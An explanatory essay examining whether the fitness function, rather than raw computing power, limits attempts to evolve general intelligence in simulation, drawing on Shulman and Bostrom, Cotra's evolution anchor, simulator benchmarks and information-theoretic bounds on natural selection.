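# Is the fitness function the bottleneck for evolving general intelligence in simulation?

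## The question and its origin

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer program that searches for good designs by making many variants, keeping the ones that do best, and making new variants from those. Biological evolution works in broadly the same way, and it produced the human brain. Several philosophers and computer scientists have argued from this that human-level artificial intelligence is within reach, perhaps through simulated evolution. Any such simulation needs a fitness function, meaning whatever determines how many offspring a variant leaves. It can be a score that a programmer defines, or a simulated world in which some creatures survive and others starve. In 2014, a commenter in an online reading group asked, more or less, whether the fitness function would hold such a project back more than computing power or anything else.

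### How an evolutionary algorithm works

Suppose an engineer wants a simulated rover that collects food pellets in a walled arena. Ten numbers fix how strongly the rover's sensors drive its wheels, and those ten numbers are its genome. The engineer starts with twenty random genomes and runs a loop:

1. Vary: change one number in each genome by a small random amount.
2. Evaluate: let each rover drive for one simulated minute and count the pellets it reaches.
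3. Select: keep the five genomes with the highest counts, delete the other fifteen, and make four copies of each survivor.
4. Repeat from step 1.

Most of the first rovers will spin on the spot or run into a wall. But if one drifts even slightly towards food, it reaches a pellet or two while the others reach none, and its descendants soon make up most of the population. After enough rounds, the rovers drive fairly directly towards food, although nobody has programmed them to. Nearly all the computation happens in step 2. If the simulated physics advances in hundredths of a second, a minute of driving takes 6,000 updates per rover and 120,000 per generation, while the variation step needs a few dozen random numbers.

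*Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (Taylor, 2018) divides the process into three steps, which are generating a body or behaviour from the genetic description, evaluating it, and reproducing with variation. The four-step loop leaves the generating step implicit. Researchers call the mapping from genome to body or behaviour the encoding, and it can also limit what evolves. For example, if a rover's genome is just ten numbers that link its sensors to its wheels, no amount of selection will give it a memory.

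The pellet count is an explicit fitness function, because a programmer's formula assigns the score. The engineer could instead drop the count and give each rover a battery that driving drains and food recharges. A rover would split in two when its battery was full and be removed when it was flat. Fitness would then be implicit, because nobody would rank the rovers, and those that found food would become common simply by lasting long enough to copy themselves. The biologist Thomas Ray argued for implicit fitness when he described Tierra, his world of self-copying computer programs. In a passage quoted in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* (2017), he wrote that artificial selection "can never be as creative as natural selection", since organisms under a preset score are not free to find their own ways of exploiting one another. The same chapter adds that self-copying is not enough unless the world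 also lets new kinds of interaction evolve. Switching to implicit fitness would achieve very little in the rover arena, where rovers can do nothing but eat.

Some authors use the term "fitness function" only for explicit functions. *Genesis* (2026), which presents a platform for evolution without a score, holds that biological evolution has no such function. In the wider sense, a fitness function doesn't have to be written by anyone, so survival in the wild counts as one.

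A selection pressure is any feature of the environment that makes some heritable traits leave more offspring than others. Walls between the rovers and their food favor rovers that steer around obstacles, and faster-draining batteries favor rovers that drive economically. Whether any set of pressures would produce general intelligence is a separate question. General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve a wide range of problems, including ones its ancestors never faced, and a rover that is good at driving to food pellets has none of this ability.

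The rovers will also stop improving. Once they collect every pellet, there is nothing left to select for, whereas life on Earth has kept producing new kinds of organism for billions of years. Evolution that keeps producing new and more complex adaptations without levelling off is called open-ended evolution. *On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (2024) traces the phrase to work from 1991 and lists recreating such a system artificially as an open challenge. *Unsupervised Learning in Complex Systems* (2023) points out that no single simple test for open-endedness exists. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) judged that the artificial-life models of its day could not reach the degree of open-endedness seen in biology, and that the mechanisms were too poorly understood to engineer. Open-endedness is different from intelligence, since evolution could produce new organisms endlessly without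 making any of them intelligent, but the one process known to have produced human intelligence was open-ended.

### The argument from evolutionary algorithms

Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, gave an early argument that evolution's success bodes well for engineers. He pointed out that intelligence evolved independently in vertebrates and in molluscs, and compared this with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it. He thought the missing ingredient was processing power, and that the computers of the time had a hundred thousand to a million times too little. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) doubted that even a billion times the processing power of the day would be enough with the ideas then current.

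Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduced the reasoning to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do that, people can produce artificial intelligence before long. The second premise rests on the idea that evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to go much faster. Chalmers also listed possible objections, including that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complex to duplicate artificially. He names simulating evolution as one route to artificial intelligence, alongside brain emulation, machine learning and direct programming, so his argument does not depend on it.

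Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated out the version that does depend on it. They call it the argument from evolutionary algorithms, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then producing it is "non-hard" for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long, people will have computers fast enough to recreate, on a human timescale, all the optimisation power that natural selection exerted in the human past.
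4. So, before long, people will be able to match some of evolution's results by running genetic algorithms (a common type of evolutionary algorithm), and those results include human-level intelligence.

Premise 1 is not in dispute. In premise 2, "non-hard" means that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to the human brain, and that most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. The contrasting hypothesis is that only one such planet in 10^1000 does. Either way, humans would find themselves on a planet where such intelligence evolved, so their existence alone cannot settle whether premise 2 is true.

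Premise 3 concerns the amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom use a count of neurons to estimate that a simulation running for a year would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second). They judge this to be out of reach even after another century of steady growth in computing power. The argument therefore depends on how many orders of magnitude a more efficient search could save. They decline to estimate that, so they set out the argument without claiming that it succeeds.

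None of the premises mentions a fitness function. Shulman and Bostrom bring it up only when discussing premise 3, where they call it "typically the most computationally expensive component" of an evolutionary algorithm. Yet the step from 3 to 4 depends on it, because selection has to favour intelligence in order to produce it. A computer could apply as much optimisation power as natural selection ever did and only breed agents that are slightly better at collecting pellets.

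### The objection from the reading group

Bostrom repeated the estimate in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened a discussion of the relevant chapter on the forum LessWrong. A commenter named paulfchristiano suggested there that a successful program might be worth $500 billion, which would buy about ten thousand very large supercomputers for a year. That would still be ten to twenty orders of magnitude short of the computing power needed. Another commenter, leplen, replied with two complaints.

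One complaint, from leplen, is that the published figure covers the simulation of neurons but includes nothing for the fitness function, although the text itself describes that function as the most computationally demanding part. This is only half right. Shulman and Bostrom use the neuron count as a stand-in for fitness evaluation, because measuring how good an artificial brain is plausibly requires simulating its development, learning and cognition. They acknowledge that the count leaves out the body and the surrounding world. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) repeated the complaint against a forecast that used the computation of evolution as an upper bound on what artificial general intelligence would need. The post suggested that the error could be many orders of magnitude, but said its size was unclear.

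The other complaint, which leplen thought more serious, is about design. Biologists and computer scientists often picture fitness as a landscape in which each possible genome is a point on a map, its fitness is the height at that point, and evolution climbs. The difficulty is designing a landscape that leads up to general intelligence rather than to some specialised trick. Suppose the pellets in the rover arena always lie to the left. A rover that circles left collects them all, and ten numbers are enough for that. A rover that could learn where food tends to be would need more machinery and would spend part of its minute exploring, so it would score lower and die out. If the engineer scatters the pellets at random, a simple rule such as "turn towards the nearest one" still beats learning. A short, fixed list of problems will usually have a simple specialised solution. General learning is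 an advantage only where the problems vary in ways that no simple rule covers, and it is far from obvious how to specify such a world.

leplen guessed that a mixture of cooperation and competition with equally intelligent humans set off an arms race in human intelligence, but nobody really knows which fitness function led to humans or to their ancestors. The comment also lists decisions that any real attempt would face, including whether the simulated creatures get time to learn before the evaluation and whether learning changes their neural structure. leplen thought that estimating numbers for the neurons while these questions remained open addressed what was arguably the easiest part of the problem.

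Leplen's comment cites no experiment, but it gets some support from Jeavons, who studied evolutionary algorithms from a computer science perspective and concluded that evolutionary mechanisms generally need considerable fine-tuning. That makes the worry reasonable, though it does not establish that designing the landscape is harder than paying for the computation. Shulman and Bostrom, by contrast, find it plausible that an artificial environment built to reward abstract reasoning and general problem-solving would evolve intelligence more efficiently than a copy of nature would. In the reading group, a commenter called torekp made a similar point, that an algorithm can have reproduction built in and tied directly to performance on an intelligence test.

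This exchange raises two questions. The first is how far the fitness function limits what evolves. The second is whether an engineer can remove selection pressures that seem unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, without losing whatever made intelligence evolve. Answering one may not answer the other. An engineer might remove the parasites without losing anything and still not know what to put in their place to favour general learners. Or the parasites might matter, in which case the simulation has to include them and evaluating fitness takes more computation than expected.

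### Complexity and bottlenecks

People who say that the fitness function for general intelligence would have to be "complex" can mean three different things by it:

- the length of its description, that is, how much an engineer has to write down
- the computation it takes to run
- the variety of challenges it poses to the creatures under selection

The rover's task has a short description (count the pellets, plus a page or so of physics), requires moderate computation, and offers almost no variety. The rules of chess are also short, and checking a move takes almost no computation, but a tournament against strong opponents presents an immense number of different positions, though all within the same game. Using a weather model to decide where the pellets fall could multiply the computation a millionfold without changing the rover's task. Natural selection has about the shortest description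 there is, if the physics is left out, and it poses more kinds of challenge than anyone has listed. Nature also didn't have to simulate the physics, since evolution had a physically realistic world "for free", as Shulman and Bostrom remark.

These differences matter for leplen's objection. If general intelligence requires variety, and short rules that need little computation can produce it, then the computation needed for the fitness function may be a minor problem even though its design is a major one. If variety comes only with detailed physics and large populations of other creatures, both are major problems.

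"Bottleneck" also needs a careful definition, because people in this debate disagree about what the bottleneck is. For Moravec it was hardware. Chalmers uses the word himself and applies it to software, because nobody has yet found the right algorithms. For leplen it was the fitness landscape. One testable definition of the bottleneck is the factor whose improvement, with the others held fixed, would most raise the intelligence that evolves.

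To test this in the arena, the engineer would use the original set-up as a baseline and change one thing at a time. One run changes the fitness function by rebuilding the walls and hiding the food in new places every generation. Another changes the encoding by expanding the genome to a hundred numbers, so that it can specify a memory. A third keeps the original fitness function and encoding but breeds two thousand rovers instead of twenty. All the rovers then drive in arenas that none of their ancestors encountered. If the rovers from the rebuilt arenas do best there, the fitness function was the bottleneck.

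The final trial in unfamiliar arenas is essential because pellet counts from different worlds are not comparable, and a population can always get better at its own test without becoming more intelligent. It is debatable what the trial should measure. Chalmers grants that many researchers doubt whether any single property should be called "intelligence", and he suggests comparing specific cognitive capacities instead.

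"Improvement" also needs a common measure. A hundredfold increase in population and a rebuilt arena are not obviously steps of the same size, so the fairest comparisons use the same total FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for every run and let the engineer choose how to allocate them. The answer holds only for the starting point. Rovers without memory may gain nothing from shifting walls, which would make the encoding look like the bottleneck. If they had memory, the same walls might make the most difference.

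## What it costs to evaluate fitness

Shulman and Bostrom calculate their range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS by multiplying a few inputs together, but the lower figure doesn't follow from those inputs.

### Counting the neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start with insects, because insects dominate animal life on land. About 10^19 of them are alive today. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, they would have 10^24 in total. This estimate is generous, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Allowing another factor of ten for all other animals, from copepods (tiny crustaceans) to mammals, brings the total to 10^25. Humans add very little to this, since before agriculture there were fewer than 10^7 of them, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

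Replaying a billion years of evolution in one year requires running these neurons 10^9 times faster than in life, which takes as much computation as running 10^34 neurons at normal speed. The computation needed for each neuron depends on how much biological detail the simulation includes.

| Neuron model | FLOPS per neuron | FLOPS for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
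| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley (electrically realistic) | 1,200,000 | 10^40 |
| Many compartments per neuron | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

The top of the range matches the published 10^44, but the bottom comes to 10^34, a thousand times more than the published 10^31. To reach 10^31, simulating a neuron would have to take a thousandth of an operation per second, and nothing in the paper supports that. The published figure looks like a slip, perhaps from subtracting the three orders of magnitude for abstract models twice.

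The slip affects Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough to run the least demanding version of the simulation. The fastest supercomputer of the time ran at 10^16 FLOPS, and commodity computers were gaining an order of magnitude every 6.7 years. A century at that rate adds fifteen orders of magnitude and gives almost exactly 10^31 FLOPS, which would be roughly enough on the published figure. The corrected figure of 10^34 is a thousand times higher, so their conclusion holds.

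The same work could be spread over more years, so the total in FLOP is more useful for comparisons. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the corrected range is 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra drafted a long report that forecast when someone could afford to train "transformative" AI, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She derived several estimates of the necessary computation from biology and called them anchors. The largest, the evolution anchor, assumes that training will take as much computation as all animal brains have performed since the first neurons. The post *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* quotes her inputs:

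- about 10^16 seconds since the first neurons
- about 10^21 animals alive at any one time
- about 10^4 FLOPS for the average animal

These multiply to 10^41 FLOP. Cotra uses a nematode, a tiny worm, as the average animal because the world's nematodes together perform about 10^25 operations per second, slightly more than she estimates for seven billion human brains at 10^15 each, and because humans did not exist for most of evolutionary history.

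Her total is close to the low end of the corrected neuron count, but this is weak confirmation, because Shulman and Bostrom get 10^25 operations per second only if simulating each neuron takes one operation per second. With their "very simple" neuron, the total is 3 × 10^44 operations.

Both totals far exceed the computation that companies have used to train any model. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP. The computation used in the largest training runs has since grown about 3.6-fold a year, according to Epoch data in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors*. Extending that rate from PaLM to late 2026 gives roughly 10^27 FLOP. This extrapolation could easily be off by a factor of a few, but that hardly matters because the evolution anchor is about a hundred trillion times larger.

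Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10% in her forecast, which centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective finds that the forecast now looks too late, mainly because she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve, and that the extreme anchors made little difference. It gives the evolution anchor as 10^45 FLOP, which doesn't match the product of her inputs.

Cotra's evolutionary anchor has no term for the computation used to simulate the environment. Her report assumes that running the model will take the overwhelming majority of the computation, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. This is clearly true for a model that only reads text. Cotra was less sure about agents that learn in a rich simulated world, but still thought it likely, because game-playing agents and their games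 used roughly similar amounts of computation and the agents' share could increase more.

In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023), Janvi Ahuja and Victoria Schmidt tried to estimate the missing term but gave up. They explain that nature did not produce the environment by performing operations, so there are no operations to count. They also could not work out how the computation required by today's simulators would grow with many more interactions. They considered asking what the simplest world that could produce intelligence would be, but the answer would be speculative and no longer anchored to what evolution did.

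They collected other people's figures instead, and these differ enormously. The smallest, from the concerns Nuño Sempere raised in the post, adds a negligible 5 × 10^27 FLOP to the anchor. This assumes that one copy of the video game Minecraft runs for the whole planet over 10^16 seconds, at Sempere's rough estimate of 500 billion operations per second. If each of the 10^21 animals had its own copy, the addition would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP, and the computation for the brains would be negligible by comparison. The largest figure, for simulating the entire Earth molecule by molecule, is 10^60 FLOP.

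Ahuja and Schmidt also used energy to revise the anchor. If all the sunlight that reached the Earth had powered computation, the total would be 6 × 10^40 FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain, or 2 × 10^40 at that of a whole human body. They treat these figures as upper bounds, slightly below Cotra's 10^41. The figures are a reassuring check on how much nature could have computed, but they don't limit the compute needed to simulate a world.

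### Adding the body and the world

The cost of an evolutionary run can be written as:

**total FLOP = population × generations × (agent + body and world) × evaluation time**

The two terms in brackets are the operations per simulated second for one individual. If many individuals share a world, the operations for simulating it are divided among them. Cotra's estimate is the case where the population is 10^21, the number of generations times the evaluation time is 10^16 seconds, simulating the agent takes 10^4 operations per simulated second, and simulating the world takes none.

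Measured simulator speeds can provide an estimate of the world term. Researchers usually report speed in environment steps per second. In each step, the agent acts, the simulator updates the world, and the agent receives new sensory input. *GPUSimBench* (2026) defines a similar measure for the physics alone, as the number of parallel copies of the simulation times the steps each copy takes, divided by the elapsed time. Nearly all fast simulators now run thousands of copies in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU).

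Two measurements near opposite ends of the range will do for worked examples:

- *FALCON-S* (2026), a flight simulator for craft that skim close to the ground, peaked at 73.6 million steps per second on an RTX 4090 GPU.
- A simulated robot hand with many moving joints ran at 150,000 steps per second on an A100 GPU, as the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) reports.

Nvidia rates the first chip at about 8 × 10^13 FLOPS and the second at about 2 × 10^13. If we count every operation each chip could have performed, one step takes about 1.1 million operations for the aircraft and 130 million for the hand. This overstates the arithmetic the simulators perform, since chips spend much of their time moving data, but it is the right count for a project that has to pay for the chips. If an agent acts fifty times per simulated second, a common rate in robotics, the aircraft's world takes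 about 6 × 10^7 FLOP per simulated second, and the hand's world takes 6.5 × 10^9.

Testing a million agents per generation for one simulated minute each, over a thousand generations, would take 6 × 10^10 simulated seconds.

**The world can take less compute than the brains.** The agents fly the aircraft, and each has a brain the size of a honeybee's, with about a million neurons. Running each brain takes 10^9 FLOPS with the very simple neuron model. In total, the brains take 6 × 10^19 FLOP and the world takes about 3 × 10^18. One RTX 4090 running at its rated speed would take eight days to simulate the brains and eleven hours to simulate the world.

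**Simulating the world can take far more compute than running the brains.** Suppose the agents control the hand, and each has a nematode's brain, which Cotra estimates at 10^4 FLOPS. Running the brains takes 6 × 10^14 FLOP, or about thirty seconds on an A100. Simulating the world takes 4 × 10^20 FLOP, or more than seven months on the same chip.

A worm has no hands, but it is in constant contact with the soil it pushes through, and there is no obvious reason why simulating this would take much less compute than simulating a hand. The next table shows the compute needed to simulate the world as a multiple of the compute needed to simulate the brain.

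| Brain | FLOPS | Aircraft world | Hand world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode | 10^4 | 6,000 | 650,000 |
| Fruit fly | 10^8 | 0.6 | 65 |
| Honeybee | 10^9 | 0.06 | 6.5 |
| Human | 10^15 | less than a millionth | less than a hundred-thousandth |

So Cotra's assumption holds easily for agents with brains like ours but fails badly for nematodes, which her estimate uses as the average animal. If every nematode needed its own simulated world, and each world took as much computation as the hand's, the total would rise from 10^41 to nearly 10^47 FLOP. leplen's complaint about the missing fitness function is therefore strongest for the long early stretch of evolution, when brains were small, and weakens as brains grow.

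Simulating the creatures in a shared world reduces the compute needed a great deal. A commenter on Sempere's post worked out how much compute a shared planet could use before it made any difference to Cotra's total. The limit is 4 × 10^24 operations per second, or about 10^10 for each square metre of the Earth's surface. Measured speeds suggest that this is too little for the very detailed physics simulation the commenter thought it would probably allow. The robot hand's world takes 6.5 × 10^9 operations per second, so each square metre gets roughly enough compute for one hand, to be shared by two million worms. The commenter suggested making the compute go further by, for example, simulating a smaller planet and using less compute on empty regions.

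The computation needed to simulate a body also depends on details that have little to do with intelligence. In *LocoMuJoCo* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot ran at about 10,600 steps per second at best on one common physics engine, while an older version of the same robot, with much simpler collision shapes and tuned settings, reached 340,000. Muscles add more computation. According to *Scaling Whole-Body Human Musculoskeletal Behavior Emulation for Specificity and Diversity* (2026), a human body with muscles and anatomical joints gives the physics engine more constraints to solve than a robot body does, and their number keeps changing. Vision also slows the simulation. *BiGym 2.0* (2026) reports that a single humanoid in a household runs at 7 to 11 times real time, and at 4 to 6 times with three low-resolution cameras switched on.

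Speed comparisons between simulators are rough. The survey of robot hands found that 19 of 47 papers using GPU simulators did not report the number of copies run, and that some published speeds include the agent's learning time while others don't. These differences in reporting could account for a threefold gap between two simulators, but not a gap of several hundredfold.

Simulators have also become much faster. *MIMIC-MJX* (2025), which simulates the bodies of flies and rats, reports up to 40 times the throughput of an earlier fly simulation that ran on CPUs. *Craftax* (2024) rewrites Crafter, a game with procedurally generated worlds and long chains of skills to master. The rewrite runs 257 times faster than the original, and a much richer version still runs 169 times faster. The added variety slowed the game by less than a factor of two, so a varied world need not be slow to simulate,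 though this doesn't show whether such a game is enough to evolve intelligence. Most of these gains come from moving the simulation onto a GPU, which can be done only once.

Total FLOP also doesn't show how long a run would take. Each generation has to wait for the one before it, so adding chips can only shorten a run up to a point. GPU simulators are fast because they run many copies at once, and each copy may be slow. The 150,000 steps per second for the robot hand came from 16,384 copies, or about nine steps per second each. Each simulated second took fifty steps, so every hand ran at under a fifth of real time. Shulman and Bostrom's one-year replay needs each world to run a billion times faster than real time. At ten times real time, ten thousand generations of creatures that live for 25 years would take 25,000 years, however many chips the project had. The obvious solution is to shorten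 the evaluation.

### Ways to make evaluation cheaper

Paul Christiano, who posted the $500 billion figure in the 2014 reading group, also gave reasons why the published estimate might be many orders of magnitude too high. He thought a clean theoretical understanding of evolution had more than a 1% chance of making the project tractable with the computers of the day.

**Sharing computation through gradients could save up to ten orders of magnitude.** Suppose a rover's controller had a million numbers instead of ten. An engineer could find which way to nudge each one by changing them one at a time and rerunning the trial, but that would take a million trials. Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, works backwards from the score to find the effect of every number at once, using about as much computation as three trials. The saving is therefore proportional to the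 number of parameters, as Christiano said, and reaches ten orders of magnitude at about 3 × 10^10 parameters.

The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 letters, many of them irrelevant to the brain, so 10^9 is a more realistic ceiling on the number of variables evolution had to search. A brain has far more connections than the genome has letters, but development and learning set those connections; natural selection never tested them one by one.

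The method also needs a score that changes smoothly as the parameters change, and a simulator that can pass the calculation backwards through its physics. Survival is all or nothing and collisions are abrupt, so neither changes smoothly. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that the GPU version of MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, is not differentiable, so it can't supply these gradients. Engineers can estimate gradients from many noisy trials instead, but that loses part of the saving. The largest item on Christiano's list is therefore the one that depends most on what kind of fitness function the engineer chooses.

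A well-designed test of about an hour would shorten fitness evaluation by two or three orders of magnitude for the animals that make up the bulk of the estimate. Christiano put the saving at about five. Natural selection measures fitness poorly, since a capable animal can die in a flood, and he thought that an hour in a carefully designed environment might reveal as much about a human as natural selection does. His figure is right for humans, whose generation of 25 years is about 220,000 hours, but humans contribute almost nothing to the neuron count. An insect that breeds after a month has lived for about 700 hours, and a nematode can breed within days.

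Even for humans, the hour leaves out the time it takes to raise the adult who takes the test. A newborn would score close to zero whatever its genes. Christiano expected engineers to skip most of the work of development. Unlike nature, they can copy a parent's learned connections straight into its offspring. That would shorten the evaluation but weaken the selection for learning from scratch.

The claim about noise, which Cotra also made, is better supported. Averaging trials reduces random error only with the square root of their number, so one trial of a test with a tenth of the noise is as precise as the average of a hundred trials of the noisier test.

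Christiano suggested that better mutation could save a few orders of magnitude, through well-chosen mutation rates, fitness estimates that draw on past performance, and a better mix of mutations. Shulman and Bostrom point to similar waste in nature, which keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal and doesn't exploit similarities between the effects of different mutations. If 99 mutations in 100 were predictably useless, avoiding them would save two orders of magnitude. Nobody in this exchange measured the real proportion, so "a few" is a reasonable guess. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need, because their size depended on how much life a habitat could support.

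These savings overlap, so together they come to less than the eighteen or so orders of magnitude they would add up to separately. Gradients and better mutation both reduce the number of trials, and an engineer who knows the gradient already knows which small mutations will help. A generous allowance is nine orders of magnitude for gradients and three for shorter tests. That would bring the corrected low end of 3 × 10^41 FLOP down to 3 × 10^29, about 300 times the largest training run of today, provided that the simplest neuron model is good enough and simulating the world takes almost no computation. If a project relied on selection alone, without gradients, shorter tests and better mutation might save five orders of magnitude together, leaving 3 × 10^36 FLOP, which is still billions of times the largest training run. Giving every small-brained animal its own physical world would multiply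 that by up to a million.

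## How much selection can teach a population

The computation in an evolutionary run goes into running trials, and a population learns very little from each one. A rover may hit three walls and narrowly miss a pellet during its minute in the arena, but the next generation is affected only by whether the rover was among the five that bred. *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011) treats selection as a process that takes information from the environment and codes it into DNA. This information is naturally measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely, so each bit halves the remaining possibilities.

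### The simple bound

Suppose selection keeps a fraction s of the population, and some variant makes up a fraction p of it beforehand. Even if every carrier survives, the variant makes up at most p/s afterwards, so its share grows by a factor of at most 1/s. Now suppose a good design depends on b yes-or-no choices in the genome. In a random population, about one individual in 2^b has them all right by chance. That design has to double its share b times to take over, and one generation allows at most log2(1/s) doublings. So the bound is:

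**information gained per generation ≤ log2(1/s) bits**

Keeping five rovers out of twenty makes s a quarter, which gives two bits per generation. If each of the ten numbers in a rover's genome has to be right to about one part in a thousand, each takes ten bits. The whole controller then needs 100 bits, which takes at least fifty generations.

Harsher selection adds information slowly, because the number of bits gained grows with the logarithm of the selection ratio. Keeping the best one in a million gives about 20 bits per generation. A run with a million agents per generation and a thousand generations, like the one estimated earlier, could therefore gather at most 20,000 bits, or about a page of text.

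The same calculation works for animals. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* calculates that selection provides three bits of information when a couple has 16 children and two survive to breed. It puts the figure for mammals at roughly one bit per generation, divided among all the genes under selection in the whole population.

Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, estimates that animals have gone through about 100 million generations in the half-billion years since brains became complex. At one bit per generation, that is 10^8 bits, or 12.5 megabytes. By comparison, the human genome could hold some 700 megabytes at two bits per letter, though most of it is probably close to random. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, note that selection clearly preserves at least 7% of the sequence, which would naively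 come to 49 megabytes.

That is four times what the simple bound allows for the time since the first complex brains. The two figures are compatible because animals inherited many of their genes from microbes, which had billions of years of much shorter generations. But the bound leaves so little room that its assumptions are worth checking.

### Sex and weak selection

Worden first published his speed limit in 1995. If each pair has n offspring on average, the long-run gain is at most about log2(n/2) bits per generation, which is the simple bound with s = 2/n. He counts information in the organism's traits, not its DNA. For example, a species that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed gains one bit.

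The limit assumes that an individual's genes determine its chance of having offspring, regardless of its competitors. It also applies only to averages over long periods, so evolution can exceed it for a while. For example, moles' descendants could regain eyes quickly if the old instructions had survived unused in their DNA. Worden argued that the limit holds with or without sexual reproduction, though he grants that his mathematics was not rigorous.

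Real rates would usually be lower still. Worden imagines a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. If it evolves in ten stages of four bits, each stage needs about 130 generations to spread, so the average gain is 0.03 bits per generation.

In 1999 the physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer, which Worden quotes and disputes. MacKay's model genome has G sites, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles every generation and the fitter half survives. It gains about one bit per generation with mutation alone, but on the order of √G bits with sexual recombination.

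In a random population whose genomes have G sites, the number of good sites averages G/2 with a standard deviation of √G/2, so the fitter half averages about 0.4√G more good sites than the population as a whole. Recombination then shuffles the survivors' genes, which restores the spread and lets the next round of deaths raise the average again. With 10^8 sites, the gain is about 4,000 good sites per generation.

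Worden's main objection is that fitness doesn't add up like this. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, and a nerve cell that connects to the wrong type of partner may ruin the circuit. Fitness is then closer to a product, in which a single zero makes the whole product zero. This objection is convincing for the first assembly of a new organ, but much less so for tuning an organ that already works, since many small changes can each make it slightly better.

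Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, found a more general limit. They compare the populations that selection tends to produce with those that chance alone would have produced, and measure the difference in bits. For a population of constant size N, in standard models of reproduction, they prove that

**information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C**

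where C measures how much fitness varies within the population. The factor k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If a fraction s survives and breeds equally, C works out at log2(1/s). The ceiling is therefore N or 2N times the simple bound.

The rovers show where the extra room comes from. There are 15,504 ways to choose five survivors out of twenty, so the full list of survivors can hold almost 14 bits. The two-bit limit describes how far one variant can spread. When many genes each matter a little, a single round of deaths can shift all of them slightly. (The new ceiling for asexual rovers is 40 bits, more than the list can hold, because the measure also counts the loss of variety in the population.)

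A population approaches the higher ceiling only if selection on each gene is weak. In the extreme case where only carriers of one gene variant may breed, Hledík and colleagues get the older, stricter limit. Their formula would allow a population of 10,000 to gain 600 bits per generation with only slight differences in fitness. At that rate, a million generations would be enough to fill a tenth of the human genome. They doubt that this happened, because some selection was probably strong and some of it reversed over time.

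Populations also have to retain the information they gain, since mutation keeps damaging it. In one simulation, 40 individuals with 1,000 genes of small effect retained 88 bits under very mild selection. Populations without recombination retained less for the same variation in fitness.

The fitness function therefore partly determines how much a population can learn in each generation. A large, sexually reproducing population can acquire many small improvements in parallel if each one raises the score, but a bigger population helps far less if the score stays at zero until forty parts fit together.

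### Measuring what a genome has learned

In 2000, Adami, Ofria and Collier, in *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, tracked this accumulation in digital organisms, self-copying programs like those in Tierra, which compete for processor time. Their method lines up the genomes in a population and looks at one position at a time. If nearly every survivor has the same instruction there, changing it must be harmful, so the position holds information about how to live in that world. If the instructions vary freely, it holds none. The estimate of genomic complexity is

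**complexity ≈ genome length − sum of the variability at each position**

with variability scaled to run from 0 (all the same) to 1 (completely random). Adami and colleagues found that complexity is forced to increase in a fixed environment. They compare selection to Maxwell's demon, an imaginary gatekeeper that lets molecules through in one direction only, since selection lets useful information into the genome and resists its loss. *Is information a selectable trait?* (2014) describes a study of this type, in which asexual digital organisms adapted to a single niche and the estimated information rose steadily with fitness.

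Estimates of this kind can be badly wrong when genes interact. Peck and Waxman illustrate this with a standard model in which the amount of interaction can be adjusted. Without interactions, evolution always finds the best possible genome, but when every site affects every other, a population whose genome has five million sites gets stuck after about 17 beneficial mutations, at a genome that any single change would make worse. Every site then appears to hold two bits, ten million in all, although selection has changed almost none of them. The rise that Adami and colleagues saw is good evidence that selection was adding information, but the exact number of bits is less certain.

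### Short rules and complex organisms

In one sense, a simple fitness function can yield only simple organisms. *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution* defines the Kolmogorov complexity of a thing as the length of its shortest possible description. An evolved rover can be described by the program that produced it, the random numbers the program used, and the rover's place in the final population, because anyone who reran the program with those numbers would get the same rover. Apart from the random numbers, then, a short program can produce only things that have short descriptions.

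But the length of a description is a poor measure of skill, because it leaves out the computation needed to get from the description to the behaviour. A perfect chess player can be described in about a page. It follows every possible line of play to the end and chooses a move that leads to the best result, but no computer could ever finish that search. A player who has to move within a few minutes needs a large store of patterns and habits instead. These all follow from the rules, but working them out takes an enormous number of games. An evolving population can play those games in advance and store the results in its genomes, much as chess programs that train against themselves store what they learn in a neural network.

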